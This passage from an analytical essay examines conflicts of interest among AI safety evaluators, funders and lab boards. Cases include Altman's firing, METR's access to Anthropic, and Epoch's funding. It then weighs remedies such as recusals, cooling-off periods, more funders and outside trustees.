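Altman's dismissal is also the best evidence that oversight can lose legitimacy because it seems to serve one group. The theory that the firing was an effective altruist coup was mostly wrong, but the merger talks and Toner's ties to Anthropic made it easy to believe. The directors published no evidence, so Altman's supporters could explain the firing by pointing to who the directors were.

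Christiano's government work fits this pattern least. NIST employees reportedly threatened to resign because of his ties to effective altruism, yet the testing program survived a change of president and he kept his job. Government tests may be easier to accept because an elected administration can close the program or replace its staff. OpenAI's employees could not replace the directors who fired Altman and could respond only by threatening to leave.

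In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks meant that a large company was frightening officials into passing rules that hurt smaller rivals, whereas regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. He held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

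Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn founder and former OpenAI director Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

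California's SB 53 is a good test of Sacks's charge, because Newsom had signed it only weeks earlier. Sacks was right that people with a shared history were promoting the same policy, since Beckstead's group sponsored the law and Anthropic supported it. But the law's main duties fall on large developers, including Anthropic, so it places little direct burden on startups. Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill is better evidence of capture in the usual sense, because the company was helping to write its own rules.

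In September 2026, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* compared AI safety groups to what it calls the "censorship industry" of the social media era. The article attacked METR partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders. Her opinion of immigration has no bearing on whether METR's tests of AI models are sound. But METR may soon need the confidence of people who find the article persuasive, especially if Congress requires companies to admit evaluators.

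Sacks feared that this network would use government to restrain the industry's smaller firms. Some people who worry about AI make nearly the opposite complaint, that the network is too close to the industry to restrain any company. A commenter on Christiano's statement argued that AI companies had captured AI safety, and had resigned from Constellation, a research center that AI safety groups share, partly because of Christiano's decision. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a member of the safety community, similarly argues that outside testing has ended up helping the companies.

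### Whether evaluators depend on Anthropic's money

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made the financial version of this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that promote independent testing of AI. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine oil companies in the same position, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". He argued that the public would doubt such an evaluator even if its staff were honest.

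The complaint fits some groups better than others. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it says on its website that it can't accept donations from frontier lab employees either. Barnes had said in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR was right to tighten this rule, since Anthropic's employees have become so rich. It still accepts money through pooled funds, which can make the original donors hard to trace.

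Other research groups rely more heavily on a single funder. Epoch AI publishes influential benchmarks and estimates of AI progress. Its *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million. The money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, so it doesn't tie Epoch closely to Anthropic, but it makes one funder's opinion very important to Epoch's future.

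The connection to the labs may soon become more direct. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, and the next large source of money for this field will be shares in the two labs whose systems its grantees examine. By one projection, new giving will be about $37 billion a year, more than five times what Coefficient Giving directed in 12 years, though most of that would go to other causes. An Anthropic employee wrote in the discussion of Carlsmith's post that the company adds three dollars for every dollar that early employees donate, on up to half their shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* discusses what will happen if donations from a company's staff become the main source of money for the groups that oversee it. A fall in the company's share price could then cut those groups' budgets, even if no donor interferes.

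METR's work at Anthropic suggests that control over access is a more immediate problem than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's staff would get "employee-like access". A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and the kind of evidence that was missing, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning.

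Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. The comparison is fair, but stricter rules about friendships would not have prevented the redactions, because Anthropic would have had the same power over reviewers who had no ties to its staff.

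Accenture, a consulting firm, has no obvious place in this network, but Anthropic pays it to evaluate the company, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. METR takes no payment but has closer personal ties, so neither evaluator is fully independent. Their reports would be most convincing where they agreed, because their main biases come from different sources.

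Outside evaluators also supply less of the evidence than the companies themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the documents that companies publish about their models, 68 percent of which the companies had done internally. Funding for the rest was concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, more than chance would explain. The count doesn't show which tests mattered most, but it suggests that the first concern about independence should be companies testing their own models.

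### What each remedy would have changed

Critics of this network have called for cooling-off periods, published recusals, more funders and trustees from outside it. Each would have changed some of these cases and left others as they were:

| Remedy | Case it would have changed most | Likely effect | Case it would not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Christiano's move to OpenAI's board | He would have left the government and waited | Karnofsky's conflict at OpenAI |
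| Published recusals | Toner's part in the merger talks | The other three directors would have decided | Beckstead's reliance on FTX |
| More funders | CSET's reliance on Open Philanthropy | One donor's opinion would have mattered less | Altman's return to OpenAI |
| Outside trustees | Anthropic's first trust | Fewer trustees with ties to Moskovitz's money | The limits on ARC's tests |

A cooling-off period makes people wait between a public job and a private one. At the SEC, former senior officials can't personally appear before the agency on behalf of clients for a year after they leave. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. A stricter version that delayed the new job would have kept Christiano off OpenAI's board until at least late 2027 if he had left the government in September 2026. That would have helped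 protect what he knew about other companies' models, but it would also have kept one of the most qualified overseers off the board during the year he considered so dangerous.

The same rule, applied to moves in the other direction, would have delayed his government job by a year in 2024, when the new institute badly needed someone who could test models. Waiting 12 months would not have removed Karnofsky's conflict of interest, because he would still have been married. Cooling-off periods work best for people who are easy to replace, and few of this group's technical experts were.

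Published recusals are easier and would have improved more of the cases. American heart associations use a sensible version when they write medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, an expert with a financial tie to a relevant company, or to a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, Karnofsky could have told Tuna what he knew about OpenAI and left the grant decision to her. Toner could have answered questions about Anthropic and let the other directors decide whether to merge. OpenAI might have acted as it did anyway, but Altman's supporters would have had less reason to call the merger talks a plot.

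Recusal works poorly when a conflict of interest covers most of the job, and in such cases the person should not take the post. Beckstead could have recused himself from grants to his own charities, but no one running the Future Fund could avoid the question of where its money came from. Karnofsky had the same difficulty at OpenAI.

More funders would have helped CSET by giving it less reason to think about one donor's approval. Coefficient Giving itself published a post called "AI safety and security need more funders", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But the Future Fund, a second large funder, relied on similar people and ideas. A new donor adds less than it seems to if its staff ask the same advisers which projects to support. Anthropic's employees may repeat this problem on a much larger scale, and with a financial interest in the company that some of their grantees would examine.

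Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluators directly, as Stanciuc reported. A pool could charge every frontier lab a fee and let a public body choose the evaluators. This would be a better use of the labs' money than voluntary gifts from their staff, because no lab could punish a harsh report by withholding payment.

Outside trustees would have changed Anthropic's first trust the most, and the company later made much of that change on its own. The trust became more independent but had less technical knowledge. Anthropic could keep most of that independence and add technical knowledge by reserving one seat for a safety researcher who has no shares in the company and no close friends there. It could also let the trustees hire their own technical staff, so they would not have to rely on Anthropic's managers to explain the risks.

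None of these remedies would have stopped Anthropic from redacting METR's evidence or made OpenAI give ARC the access it wanted in 2022. Both testers depended on the companies' permission, and a fully independent tester would have needed it too. A law could give evaluators a right to see the evidence and let a public official settle disputes over what they may publish.
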